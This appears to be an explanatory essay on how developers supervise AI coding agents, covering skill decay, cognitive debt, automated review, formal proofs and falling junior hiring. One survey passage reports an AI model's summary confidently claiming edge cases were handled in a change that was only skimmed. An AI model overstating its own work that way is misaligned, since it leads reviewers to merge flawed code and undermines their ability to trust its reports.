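| Update Assets | Adds lessons to instruction files | Learn | Turning one failure into a general rule |

A robot's supervisor has to translate her plan into commands, but a coding agent can work directly from a plan in ordinary language. Developers therefore do most of their early teaching while they plan. They then review the result, correct the agent or the code, and review again until they are satisfied.

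Writing code is the skill developers use least when supervising AI. They fixed code by hand mainly when a change was so small that explaining it would take longer. Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit discussion threads and marked 1,114 passages about supervision in the 30 they analyzed first. A third of these passages were about reviewing, and fewer than 4% were about fixing code by hand. These shares measure what people chose to write about, not how they spent their time, and the researchers had picked the threads with the most passages about supervision.

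An engineer could therefore write code less fluently than she used to and still supervise well, as long as she can foresee, recognize and diagnose problems. Those are thinking skills, which in pilots seem to fade faster than hand-flying skills.

The last stage also changes who benefits from experience. Sheridan's supervisor learned from each job, but many of today's developers write the lesson in a file for the agent. An engineer who has written "keep the same refund number when you retry" no longer has to remember the rule, so she may not notice when someone deletes it.

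The seven stages describe what developers do, and Park and colleagues did not test which habits produce better software. They also explained Sheridan's stages to the developers before asking for the diagrams, which may have made the two schemes look more alike than they are.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples mostly from industrial plants to explain why people who supervise machines tend to get worse at it. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human operator, who usually has to watch the computer and take over when it fails.

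When the operator has to take over, something unusual is probably happening, so she needs more skill than normal. But after enough time watching instead of operating, an experienced operator becomes an inexperienced one. She also remembers less about the plant, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute, because people build this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens.

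An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant, and must make decisions before she has built one. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Watching is also hard. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch something that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than she does, since she has no good basis for judging them.

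Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never get to practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulators.

This argument only partly fits coding agents. An engineer usually reviews a finished change, so she doesn't have to catch errors as they happen. She can read the change twice, or wait until tomorrow if she is tired. She also rarely takes over by hand, since she can tell the agent what to fix. So the parts of the argument about sudden takeovers and physical skill matter less, except during an outage.

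The part of Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies fully here. To judge the refund code, the engineer has to remember that replies can get lost, and she is more likely to remember this if she has recently dealt with such a failure. Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered studies and anecdotes, including one about a plant where operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were there. The later study of airline pilots is better evidence, although it had no comparison group.

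### The paradox of supervision

In a study of its own staff, Anthropic applied the same idea to coding and called it the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using Claude too much. One employee worried less about being unable to do tasks alone than about being unable to use AI safely for important tasks.

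A security engineer there described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer, and said only someone with experience would have recognized the problem. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work "the hard way".

Nobody tested whether Anthropic's staff had become worse at checking Claude's work, so these are concerns rather than findings. The closest experimental evidence comes from the Trio trial, which studied learning. Programmers who had an AI assistant fell furthest behind on debugging, one of the skills that reviewing depends on.

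The paradox also assumes that engineers must write code to stay good at checking it. If reviewing an agent's code every day is enough practice, they could stop writing code without becoming worse supervisors. That is plausible for errors they often see but less plausible for rare ones, because a reviewer who misses a double refund won't find out until a customer or an accountant notices it.

### When the agent also makes the plan

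Supervision gets harder when the engineer delegates the plan as well as the code. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues described reviewing as looking for "the gap between my intent and the result." An engineer can find that gap only if she had her own intent.

Suppose an engineer approves a refund plan that stores a single refund amount on each order. The agent's code follows the plan and passes its tests, so she finds nothing wrong when she checks the code against the plan. If she had designed the feature herself, she would probably have thought about customers who return a second item later, but because she only approved the plan, she may never have considered them.

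She can ask the agent for its reasons, and that will often help. Bainbridge thought that if an operator must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. But she may follow an explanation and still misjudge it. In a survey by Latif and colleagues, one developer wrote, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," after only skimming a change before merging it. The model's summary had confidently described the edge cases as handled.

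Some developers guard against this by doing part of the planning themselves. In the Reddit threads, one wrote pseudocode, a rough outline of a program in ordinary words, and had the agent turn it into code, partly to be sure of knowing the design. Others had the agent ask them about missing details before it started. Both habits make developers commit to decisions that they can later check the result against, but they also take up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

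### Losing a skill and not understanding a system

An engineer who has lost no skill can still miss the flaw in the refund plan if she doesn't know this shop's system. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this kind of knowledge a theory, meaning an understanding of how a program handles some part of the world. He argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) that this understanding is the main thing programmers produce and that the code is secondary.

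Someone who has the theory of a program can do three things that its documentation alone doesn't make possible. She can explain how each part relates to the world, for example that the refund ledger has several lines per order because customers return items separately. She can explain why the code is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see which existing part it resembles and so where it belongs.

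Naur's main example was a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend. The second group had the full code, design notes and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, although its structure offered a better way, which the notes discussed at length. The original programmers saw the problem instantly. Years later, other programmers took over the extended version without the first group's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

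In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone, a claim that even admirers of his essay tend to reject. Miller, in an essay on Naur, points out that the computer scientist Donald Knuth agreed that programming is theory building but did not agree that the theory is impossible to express. Naur's only evidence was two cases from experience.

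An engineer can now ask an agent how any part of a large program works and get an answer in minutes, which should make it much easier to understand a neglected program again. But the agent can work only from what somebody wrote down, so if nobody recorded why the ledger has several lines per order, it has to guess.

Programmers now use the term cognitive debt for the gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. It is a different problem from skill decay, though the two can look the same when a bug gets through.

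| | She understands this shop's refund system | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She has kept her skill | She asks about lost replies and already knows how the shop handles them | She asks about lost replies, then has to read the code to find the answer |
| She has lost it | She can explain how the shop records refunds but doesn't ask about lost replies | She can only check that the feature seems to work |

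A newly hired senior engineer starts in the top right cell and moves out of it by reading code and talking to colleagues. Reading this shop's code is less likely to help someone in the bottom left, who needs practice with failures of this kind. Skill decay takes months, while cognitive debt can build up in an afternoon if an agent rewrites the payment code. When the engineer changes jobs, she takes her remaining skill with her, but the cognitive debt stays behind.

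Survey answers suggest that cognitive debt is also much more common than skill erosion. Of the 116 developers whom Latif and colleagues surveyed, 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem that they then did not understand, while 28.4% felt their skills were eroding. The comparison is rough, since a developer could agree with the first statement after a single incident.

### What developers keep, check and accept

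Latif and colleagues observed 14 developers working with their own tools for 45 to 60 minutes, then interviewed them. No two developers kept exactly the same work for themselves. The most common choice was to set up the project and install its packages by hand, because agents sometimes pick outdated ones. Several also kept authentication (checking who a user is) and the database schema (the layout of the stored data). One wrote the entire server side by hand and let AI shape the part that users see.

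Latif and colleagues explain engineers' reluctance to delegate setup as a sensible response to risk, because a bad package is easy to avoid at the start and hard to find later. The same reasoning applies to the database schema, an architectural decision. This is modest evidence that engineers hold on to the decisions that are hardest to check. Their reasons may change, though, since agents are likely to get better at choosing packages.

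In the survey, 115 of 116 respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. These results show that developers miss errors in AI-written code, but not that they miss more than they used to. Most engineers have probably also approved a colleague's code that later failed, but the survey did not cover that.

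Only a quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Those who said they read more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (correlation −0.53) and were less likely to accept code because it looked right (−0.68). All of these answers came from the same people at the same time, so general carefulness could explain both correlations.

Between 10% and 13% of developers with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with about half of those with eight or more. The more experienced developers started programming well before Copilot came out, so they learned to check code without AI. Bainbridge was similarly concerned that some plants still relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators. But experienced developers may also read more carefully because they are responsible for more important code.

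Midway through each observed session, the researchers asked the developer to explain, fix or change part of the application they had just built. Those who had written the critical code by hand went straight to the right file. Two who had typed almost none of it did the same, and their team had a shared instruction file that made the agent use a familiar structure. Another developer kept up by reading every function name, but three could not find the code.

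Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on having written or deliberately read the code, or on sharing a convention with the agent, and not on seniority. A team can therefore limit cognitive debt without typing the code, by sharing conventions with the agent. The claim about seniority is weaker, because all three developers who got lost were juniors and only one junior was among the fast ones. With so few people, seniority could easily have mattered as well.

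Some bad decisions didn't come from a lack of skill or understanding. One developer accepted output he doubted because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Practice won't help an engineer who sees a problem and accepts the code anyway.

### An example with invented numbers

An engineer who loses skill catches fewer of an agent's errors, while a better agent makes fewer errors. The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates both effects. Suppose an engineer is responsible for 50 changes a month. At first she writes 40 by hand and delegates ten, and later she writes ten and delegates 40. Assume that her skill settles at the share of changes she writes by hand, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and that the share of the agent's errors she catches equals her skill.

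| | Mostly by hand | Mostly delegated | Mostly delegated, better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent makes | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of them with an error | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Errors the agent makes | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Share of errors she catches | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Errors that get through | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.32 |

In the middle column, the agent has become four times as reliable, but four times as many errors get through as before. Delegating more gives her more changes to check and makes her worse at checking them. If she delegates D of the 50 changes and the agent's error rate is e, then e × D × (D/50) errors get through. Delegating four times as much therefore lets through 16 times as many errors at the same error rate. To keep the number of errors that get through from rising, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 20% to 1.25%.

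When agents have a 1% error rate, fewer errors get through than at the start, even though she has lost three-quarters of her skill. So lost skill matters less once agents are reliable enough. But her company may respond by asking for more software. If she delegated 200 changes a month at that rate and still wrote ten by hand, about 1.9 errors would get through.

The table also leaves out her own mistakes. If 5% of the changes she writes by hand cause problems, they add 2 errors to the first column and 0.5 to each of the others, bringing the totals to 2.4, 2.1 and 0.82. The number of errors falls slightly from the first column to the second, although her supervision has become much worse. A company that tracked only total bugs might not notice that she was catching so few of the agent's.

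Nobody has tested the assumption that skill settles at a level equal to the share of work done by hand. The colonoscopy studies are the nearest evidence, and their results conflict on whether working with AI caused any loss of skill. Reviewing code may preserve some skill, in which case the example is too pessimistic.

The example assumes that an engineer catches errors in proportion to her skill, which no one has tested. This assumption may make the example too optimistic, because a better agent probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain are harder to find. She also has to read four times as many changes, perhaps in the same number of hours. The example also treats every error as equally harmful, though a double refund does more harm than a misspelled confirmation email. A direct test would plant realistic errors in agents' changes and compare how many are caught by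 engineers who have delegated different shares of their work for a year or more.

### Automated reviewers and tests

Automated review can help the engineer catch errors. At the company that doubled its output, AI tools already reviewed most pull requests. If an automated reviewer caught 80% of the errors she misses in the middle column, 0.32 errors would get through, the same number as with the better agent.

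That only works if the reviewer catches errors that she and the first agent miss. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 20% of errors. Both will miss the same error only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they have the same blind spots, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Some developers in the Reddit threads used models from different companies because each has "its own biases and blindspots." Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. These precautions are sensible, but Park and colleagues did not measure how well they work.

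Shared instructions can also cause blind spots. If the specification tells the agent to retry when the payment company doesn't answer, a reviewer from any company may check the code against that instruction and approve it.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this type. A logic bug is behavior that breaks the unwritten rules for how a program should work, and it rarely causes a crash or other failure that automated tools detect. The double refund, for example, doesn't crash anything. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best, which suggests that companies won't need elaborate systems to benefit. But a reviewer that looks for broken rules has to work out what the rules are, and a shop's refund rules may not be in its code.

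Bainbridge's question about alarms also applies to automated reviewers. When a reviewer reports no problems, an engineer who no longer finds errors herself can't easily tell whether the code is good or the reviewer missed a bug. She could check by occasionally planting an error, but she would need enough skill to invent a realistic one.

Tests run the code, and they don't get tired or persuaded, but they check only the cases somebody thought of, as Bun's placeholder error showed. Many developers also rely on weaker checks. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 73.3% ran AI-written code and looked at the output, but only 26.7% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The faulty code that developers described to the researchers had often worked in a quick demonstration. In one case, a fix had silently turned off the checks on what users typed in.

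### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every case. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in mathematical notation and proves it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this should replace human review of AI-written code. It doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

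Formal verification used to take years of expert work, which made it impractical for most projects. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, showed that Claude could prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and it found bugs that had gone undetected for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Keles reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, a language for writing proofs, for the project. No person could read that much, but a proof checker can check the proofs without anyone reading them.

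EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small programs that test the libraries by feeding them unusual input. The proofs establish that these programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes, assuming a simplified model of the processor and operating system.

Almost every program should run without crashing, so choosing this property didn't require knowing what the libraries were for. A shop's refund code needs rules specific to refunds. Even with a valid proof that the refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid, the shop could still refund a $40 lamp twice if the order was large enough. To prevent this, the engineer needs a rule that the shop pays each refund at most once.

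A proof can be useless even if it proves the right rule. To prove anything about refunds, the agent has to describe mathematically how the payment company behaves. If that description assumes the company always replies, the proof succeeds for the same reason the tests passed with a stand-in that always replied.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the world. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to getting those two right. They write for the blog of Runtime Verification, a firm that sells such work, so they have an interest in the work being difficult. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, agrees that verified systems can still have bugs.

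Kleppmann's argument therefore holds for crashes and memory errors, which engineers may soon be able to stop looking for, but not for product decisions or the way a program deals with outside services. Proofs would still make supervision easier there, because an agent can draft the list of rules and the engineer can read that list instead of thousands of lines of code. But she has to notice if a rule is missing, and an engineer who has lost that skill is unlikely to realize she has lost it.

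### How much skill a supervisor needs

An expert whose skills declined to mere competence might still supervise almost as well as before. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, most of the benefit of expertise came from being competent at the task, and deep specialization added only a little. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, compared with 91 to 92% for everyone rated intermediate or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 60% for novices and 80 to 81% for the rest.

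That expertise was knowledge of the task. So for the refund feature, knowing how customers return things and how payment companies behave may matter more than knowing how to write the functions. Engineers could keep that knowledge while writing very little code.

This is weak evidence about hidden errors, though, because Anthropic judged success from the transcripts alone. A session that produced the double refund would probably have counted as a success, so the figures would not reflect experts' ability to catch such errors. The study also compared different people, and an expert who has lost skills may not resemble someone who has always been intermediate.

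If competence is enough, the invented example is too pessimistic. Suppose the engineer keeps catching 80% of errors as long as she does at least a fifth of the work by hand. Then missed errors in the middle column fall from 1.6 to 0.4, the same as when she wrote most of the code herself. Below a fifth, her detection rate could fall quickly, with little warning.

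## Junior hiring and the supply of future supervisors

Many of the engineers who now check agents' work learned to read code before agents could write it. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, experienced developers read AI-written code the most carefully. When these engineers retire or change jobs, companies will need to replace them. Until now, companies have mostly developed experienced engineers by hiring beginners and letting them practice.

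### How engineers become senior

Beginners have traditionally started on simple, repetitive work. LeadDev's *Why it sucks to be a junior developer right now* (2024) lists bug fixes, small improvements to features and maintenance. At the online shop, a new engineer might spend a week correcting how refund emails show foreign currencies, and a senior colleague reviewing her change points out that yen have no cents. A year or two later she builds a whole feature, such as partial refunds, and learns from an angry customer that her design can't record two refunds on one order. After more mistakes like that, she designs larger systems and reviews beginners' changes herself. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss estimates that the whole process takes about ten years.

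Agents first got good at small, well-described coding tasks, which are the ones companies hired beginners to do, so a beginner may not be hired at all. If she is, agents can also reduce what she learns from her work. If an agent repairs its own errors, she misses the kind of debugging that seems to have taught programmers in the Trio trial. If an AI tool reviews her change, a colleague may never explain the mistake to her. She can still learn by making design decisions and dealing with the results, but she will have had less practice before she starts making them.

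### Fewer jobs for the young

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from US payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

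Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

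The pattern in France is similar. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Terminations also fell, and firms that reported heavy AI use had about the same total employment as other firms. Some of these young people may have found temporary work instead.

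In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in hiring of young people as a whole, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). An earlier study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment of all workers generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of their occupations' exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, few of whom would be working as engineers or analysts.

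Business Data Lab (2026) notes that Statistics Canada also found stagnating employment among people under 30 in coding-intensive occupations, but cautions that this doesn't prove AI is responsible.

In *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, Voss reports that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 19% from its peak in late 2022, while every age group over 30 had grown and the 41-to-49 group had grown 14%. Voss read these figures off a chart in an earlier version of the ADP study. The 19% fall matches the newer 19% figure by coincidence, because the newer figure is a gap between young people in exposed and less exposed jobs of all kinds.

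Total developer employment rose 4.4% over the same period. Developers under 26 are about 8% of the workforce by Voss's estimate, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total. This helps explain why studies of whole occupations can find no effect of AI. Voss also cites the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that entry-level hiring at big technology companies had fallen 65% since 2019, although engineers' share of all hires had grown.

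### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

US interest rates rose steeply from 2022, just as many technology companies realized they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Voss also points to a tax change that made developers more expensive to employ. These changes came at about the same time as ChatGPT, so the timing of the decline isn't enough to determine which of them caused it. The number of young developers had also started to fall a couple of months before ChatGPT's release.

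Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. They compared young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms they could follow back to 2018, and adjusted for other differences between those occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
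| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring by technology companies can't explain all of it, because the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Exposed jobs had also returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs by November 2022, so the fall since then is more than the reversal of a pandemic boom.

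Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant. One reading is that young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that AI is best at written knowledge, which is also what colleges teach, so adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers can't tell which reading is correct.

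The effects of remote work on junior hiring are also difficult to separate from those of AI. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. But *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that in France, jobs that are easier to do remotely are also easier to automate.

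A general slowdown in hiring could also produce much of the pattern. When companies neither hire nor fire, people with jobs keep them and new graduates struggle to find work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds. They also found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to assist their own work. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

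The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and found a smaller gap in national surveys than in the ADP data. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, including software, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Layoffs

Narayanan and Kapoor checked well-known layoffs for signs that companies were replacing engineers with agents, and found that AI was usually a poor explanation. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure.

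Since March 2025, New York's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if AI played a part. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Employers may not want to tell a regulator that they replaced people with software, but the filings still suggest that AI caused few large layoffs in the state.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is more likely to make companies stop hiring than lay people off, because a company that fires experienced engineers loses the knowledge it needs to use agents well. The payroll data fit this, as does a Bank of Canada analysis, which found that workers in highly exposed occupations faced a higher risk of unemployment mainly because they had more trouble finding jobs. The increase in risk began after 2019, though, so AI can't be the whole cause.

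Companies may also cut back because of what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. A hiring freeze based on the same expectation would keep beginners out even if agents couldn't yet do their work.

### Who pays for training

A company that trains a beginner may lose her to a competitor just as she becomes useful. Every software company needs senior engineers, but each would rather hire ones that another company trained. A MongoDB employee, writing on emptysqua.re, calls this a tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that farmers ruin because each gains by grazing more animals.

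Agents can make this problem worse by lowering the value of what a beginner produces during training. In an example with invented numbers, training takes three years, and half of all trainees leave when they finish. A trained engineer is then worth $300,000 more than her pay to whichever company employs her.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equipment, per year | $110,000 | $110,000 |
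| Senior colleagues' teaching time, per year | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Value of her work, per year | $120,000 | $70,000 |
| Net cost of three years' training | $60,000 | $210,000 |
| Average gain to the company that trained her | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| That company's result | +$90,000 | −$60,000 |
| Result for all companies together | +$240,000 | +$90,000 |

Before agents, training paid off if at least 20% of trainees stayed, but with agents 70% have to stay. The company in the example stops hiring beginners, even though training them is still worthwhile for the industry as a whole. If every company does the same, nobody trains the next generation of seniors. If the process takes about ten years, as Voss estimates, the shortage won't be obvious until the mid-2030s, and by then it can't be fixed quickly.

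Senior engineers may also have less time to teach beginners because code review takes up more of their time. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which the time spent on code review rose by 441%.

In theory, beginners could solve the problem by paying for their own training. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that workers will accept lower pay while they learn skills they can take to any employer. In the example, a pay cut of $20,000 a year would let the company break even. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers have so far changed how many young people they hire rather than their base pay.

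The example also depends heavily on the assumption that agents make a beginner's work less valuable. If a beginner could use an agent to produce work worth $140,000 a year, she would cover her costs from the start, and it wouldn't matter whether she left. MongoDB's experience before agents was close to this. Many of its young hires left after a few years, but the MongoDB employee thinks their work as juniors was worth the investment, and some who stayed are now its most senior experts.

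### Mentoring

Beginners who do get hired may learn less from their colleagues, or they may learn faster from an agent. When Anthropic interviewed its staff, one employee said 80 to 90% of their questions now go to Claude. About half of those interviewed said they worked with their team as much as before, but others reported fewer chances to mentor. One senior engineer was sad that junior people came to them with fewer questions, but thought they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster."

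That is one engineer's impression, and Anthropic didn't test what the juniors had learned. Quick, good answers are useful, especially to someone too embarrassed to ask a colleague the same thing twice. But a beginner can only ask an agent questions she has thought of. A senior colleague reviewing her refund code may ask what happens if the payment company's reply gets lost, which is how she learns that replies can get lost. An agent could ask too, but in ordinary use it is more likely to write the code that handles a lost reply.

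Another senior engineer at Anthropic thought that someone earlier in their career would now need deliberate effort to keep improving. When beginners ask fewer questions, the people who decide when they are ready to supervise an agent alone also see less of what they don't know.

### Whether the missing juniors matter

Some engineers think beginners will adapt best. One Anthropic employee feared for junior developers but called them "maybe the thirstiest for new technology", and a senior colleague said the tools made junior developers more productive and bolder in choosing projects. This is a good reason to hire them, but a weaker reason to expect them to become good supervisors, because experienced engineers can learn a new tool in weeks, but judgment about payment systems takes years to develop.

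Future supervisors could also come from other occupations, whose members already do nearly as well with coding agents as software workers do. Voss cites a figure from the software company Vercel that 63% of people who build software mainly by prompting are not developers. An accountant directing an agent would probably notice that refunds don't match the books, but would be less likely to ask what happens when a request is retried. Voss also cites a study by the security firm Veracode in which 45% of AI-generated code failed basic security tests. These new builders may therefore increase both the supply of people who can direct agents and the demand for experienced reviewers.

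Agents might also teach beginners the skills they used to learn from small tasks. Trials of AI tutors are encouraging, but nobody has shown that beginners who learn this way at work become good reviewers ten years later.

The most important reply is that the industry may not need many supervisors by then. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that agents will have made an engineer's skill worthless by the time she finishes training. The expected gain to all companies together then falls from $300,000 to $150,000, less than the $210,000 it costs to train her. Companies that stop hiring beginners would be making a sensible bet, not just leaving the cost of training to others.

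But training too few engineers is harder to correct than training too many. If companies train too many, they waste some money, and the engineers may have to find other work. If they train too few and still need them, no amount of money will produce someone with ten years' experience in one year. That is an argument for continuing to train some beginners even if the average return looks poor.

### What employers and colleges are doing

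Companies have responded in opposite ways. According to Voss, IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring because it expects beginners with AI to do work that used to require seniors. It has redesigned the job around talking to customers and writing specifications, which is close to the planning role that many people predict for engineers in general. Salesforce hired no engineers in its last fiscal year.

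MongoDB still hires interns and new graduates. A blogger whose company had hired a junior developer, a mid-level developer and an intern within a month argued in *The role of junior developers in the world of LLMs* that AI had not changed the economics of hiring beginners. These are individual cases, and more employers seem to expect cuts. In a 2025 LeadDev survey of more than 880 engineering leaders, 54% expected a long-term reduction in junior positions, although only 18% expected fewer junior hires within a year.

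Job postings on Indeed have been rising since May 2025, which Voss takes as a possible sign of a turnaround. Voss suggested watching whether the next Stanford update showed the same for young workers. That update, released in August 2026, showed that the gap had widened.

Anthropic says it is supporting CodePath, which teaches computer science to college students, as CodePath adapts its courses to AI-assisted work. Government changes are harder to find. The French Treasury has noted an apparent slowdown in young people's employment, but says studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs. That uncertainty gives a government little basis for deciding how many engineers to train.
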